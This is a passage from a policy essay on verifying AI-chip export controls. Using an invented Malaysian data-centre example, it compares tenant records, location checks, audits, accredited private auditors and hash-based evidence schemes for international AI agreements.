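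17.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations at which US developers once had to report a training run. The November rule sets its threshold by computing speed instead of total operations, so the operator would also have to report the largest number of chips each tenant had at any one time.

Location checks and registries would be useful here, even though neither identifies a tenant. An operator could hide a tenant by leaving its account out of the report, and the rest of the report would still be consistent. But if a registry listed 4,000 chips at the site and location checks showed that all of them were running, the auditor would know that the operator had to account for 17.5 million chip-hours. If the customers in the report had used only 12 million, the operator would have to show that the other chips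 were idle, and the electricity bill could disprove that claim.

These audits work less well when a customer splits its orders. A Hangzhou firm renting 700 chips from each of six operators would appear in six reports, probably under six names. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The operators could match the six accounts only if they had already traced each one to the same parent or found another link, such as a shared bank account.

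Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A similar warning at half the November threshold would flag all six contracts for closer customer checks.

Usage data can also show what kind of work a customer is doing, though that does not identify the controller. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using readings such as power consumption and network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that recognising training would probably be difficult if a well-resourced government were trying to disguise it.

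### How the checks compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate each check on how established it is, how reliably it would detect a violation, and how much access it needs:

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Declared use against line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
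| Audits of computing supplied | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |

A "high" rating means state-backed buyers, companies using fronts, and professional smuggling brokers would find the check difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could do so alone. None of the four checks on users and uses is rated high.

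The high rating for location checks seems generous, since they do not work on chips in transit. Calling customer checks "not invasive" is also debatable. The term means that a check uses information that is public or that the company already reports, but a private company may consider a list of its shareholders sensitive.

The instruments also answer different questions about a chip:

| Instrument | Where is it? | Who owns it? | Who uses it? | Who decides? |
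|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Within a region | No | No | No |
| Chip registry | Declared site | Legal owner | Not in current designs | No |
| Inspection | Exact site, on that day | Perhaps, from papers on site | Perhaps, from staff or contracts | Rarely |
| Customer check, with audit | Declared site | Buyer and its shareholders | Direct customer | The parent, if the ownership papers are honest |
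| Line-of-business comparison | No | No | Tests whether the named customer is plausible | May suggest that the customer is a front |
| Audit of computing supplied | Operator's sites | No | Account holder and amount used | No |
| Contracts and payments | Often | Buyer and lender | Tenant, and sometimes its customers | Often the best documents available |

Contracts can reveal control that share registers miss, such as a tenant's right to approve the operator's hardware orders or veto other tenants. Payment records can show who funds the rent, but a hidden parent can send money through a bank in Singapore.

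### What a tenant record would need

US rules already require something like a tenant record for one group of chips. An exporter seeking a licence to send H200s to China must list certain intended remote users. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees (Federal Register, 2026).

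The exporter gets most of this information from the buyer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the conditions are sound in principle but very difficult to verify inside China, where shell companies can hide who benefits and buyers can redirect chips after import. The list of intended users is also written before the sale, so it could soon be out of date.

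For the Johor cluster, a more useful record would give the account holder, its ultimate parent and headquarters, who pays, how many chips the tenant has and for how long. It would also name any large customers the tenant supplies, and the operator would update it whenever these details changed.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 clusters like the one in Johor, and smugglers have moved the chips out of 100 of them. A location check wrongly gives a "still in Johor" reading for 5% of those 100, perhaps because someone copied the chips' keys. It correctly gives that reading for 98% of the other 900.

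The check would then give a "still in Johor" reading for 5 of the 100 clusters that had moved and 882 of the 900 that had not:

chance that a cluster with this reading has moved = 5 ÷ (5 + 882) ≈ 0.6%

One reading would therefore reduce the estimated chance of smuggling from 10% to about 0.6%, a very good result for a check that needs no visit.

Suppose the tenant has a Chinese parent in 200 of the 1,000 clusters (20%). A "still in Johor" reading is equally likely with or without a Chinese parent, so the tenant would have one in about 177 of the 887 clusters with that reading, which is still 20%.

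A tenant record would change that figure. Suppose it names a Chinese parent in 60% of the clusters that have one, and wrongly names one in 1% of the others. Suppose also that the rent comes from a bank account in China for 60% of tenants with a Chinese parent and 5% of the rest, whatever the tenant record shows:

| Evidence | Clusters with a Chinese parent | Other clusters | Chance of a Chinese parent |
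|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| "Still in Johor" reading | 177 | 710 | 20% |
| Tenant record names a Chinese parent | 120 | 8 | 94% |
| Tenant record names a different parent | 80 | 792 | 9% |
| Different parent named, but rent comes from China | 48 | 40 | 55% |
| Different parent named, and rent comes from elsewhere | 32 | 752 | 4% |

The tenant record would expose most of the Chinese parents but miss 80, and payment records would help to find 48 of those.

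In practice, the payments would probably help less, because a company that hides its parent from the operator is likely to hide the source of its money too. If only 15% of the 80 concealed parents paid from China, payment records would flag 12 of them, along with 40 innocent tenants. A tenant that paid from China would then have only a 23% chance of having a Chinese parent. For a tenant that didn't, the chance would barely fall, from 9% to 8%.

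A second record is most useful when the same person could not easily falsify both. If the subsidiary supplies both the ownership chart and the statement of who pays the rent, it can tell the same lie in each. The subsidiary would find it harder to falsify a bank's transfer records or the testimony of an engineer who takes orders from someone in Hangzhou.

### Accredited private auditors

Someone would have to examine all these records, and BIS has few people to do it. Aarne and Grunewald note in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026) that BIS has one export control officer for all of South-east Asia and Australasia. It carries out about 1,500 checks a year worldwide, across all the goods it controls.

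One proposal would require importers of certain goods to hire private auditors accredited by BIS. The auditors could be accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, or new specialists. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that did not carry it out. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for exports that an approved auditor monitors.

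Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. The 4,000 chips in Johor would account for about $10,000 of the annual cost. They also estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to 14 people to run it.

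That price covers visits to count and examine servers. Tracing a tenant's parent through several countries would take lawyers and accountants much longer. But even if that work raised the cost to $100,000 a year, the total would be less than 0.1% of the cluster's roughly $144 million value.

The bigger problem is that the importer would choose and pay the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting it. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that a manager arranged a "friendly" auditor.

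An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. BIS could similarly assign auditors and pay them from a fee on importers. This would reduce the competition between auditors that Aarne and Grunewald want, but competing for clients also tempts auditors to be lenient.

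### Who should hold the records?

A list of tenants is commercially valuable because a rival that learned how many chips a company had rented, and from which month, could guess when that company's next model would be ready. Operators would also worry that an auditor working for several cloud companies might pass their prices on to competitors.

Privacy law is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that cloud companies' checks on their customers conflict with privacy rules. The objection is weaker for a corporate customer's name and headquarters than for the names and addresses of its individual shareholders, which are personal data.

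Limiting the records to large tenants would reduce both problems. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that customer checks suit training, where a few identifiable customers rent many chips for a long time. The checks are much harder to apply when customers use finished models, because software may send huge numbers of small requests from many accounts.

BIS would be the obvious agency to keep the records, but it has kept its own records poorly. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS had not ensured that its data on end-use checks were complete, and that some documents were at risk of being lost because nobody kept them centrally (OIG, 2026). Inspectors had also collected evidence that supervisors did not receive.

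As a reasonable compromise, the operator could keep the contracts and bills, an auditor could examine them on site, and BIS could receive only the parent company's name and the amount of computing for each tenant above a threshold. BIS would then hold less information that could be lost or leaked, but it would rely more on the operator to preserve the originals, so the auditor would need to keep some proof of what they contained.

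### Could rival governments share the evidence?

The United States can demand records from companies that want more American chips. Under an international agreement on AI, it might instead have to exchange evidence with China, and each government would suspect the other of using inspections to spy.

Such an agreement might not require identifying every tenant's parent company. If it limited the size of training runs, inspectors would mainly need to know what each data centre's chips had done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centres keep records of their chips' activity and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. If inspectors could verify 17 million of the Johor cluster's 17.5 million chip-hours, the remaining 500,000 would allow only about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of a 10²⁶-operation training run.

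Inspectors would test the accounts by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Building one would be difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses the earlier stage of collecting evidence that neither side can alter. Its design uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically work out the data from the hash alone.

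1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world hash the traffic and send the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The operator receives a copy of everything the devices send, to confirm that they are not leaking its data.
3. The operator stores the original traffic.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility checks the data without showing them to the inspectors.

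Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a monitored data centre, but it would not by itself show who ordered the work.

Governments could use hashes for tenant records too. The cloud firm could give inspectors a hash of each record when a lease begins and reveal the record only if a dispute arose, which would prevent the firm from rewriting it later. The firm would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an inspector could hash the names of a few thousand known companies and see which one matched. But if the firm recorded a false parent company, the hash would only show that the record had not changed since the lease began.

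Belfield suggests giving auditors of large data centres detailed but anonymised usage reports, and says an international agency could eventually monitor compliance. Anonymity would make governments more willing to take part, but it would remove the name that an export official needs. It might still be possible to give each ultimate parent a single code number for use in every country. The agency could then add up a parent's computing across borders without publishing the parent's name, provided that somebody had first identified the parent correctly.

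None of this covers data centres that a government keeps secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out forbidden work elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes checks that rely on personnel, such as whistleblower programmes, which could reveal a secret site or a falsely declared parent company. Speaking up would be much riskier for an employee in a closed political system than for one at an American server builder.

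Much of the research also leaves the political obstacles for later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, considers only the technical feasibility of verification methods, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. For tenant records, those problems may be harder than the technical ones, since operators' billing systems already contain the data. Malaysia could require a cloud firm to hand over the records without any new technology, but it would then have to decide whether to give the US government the name of a Chinese customer.
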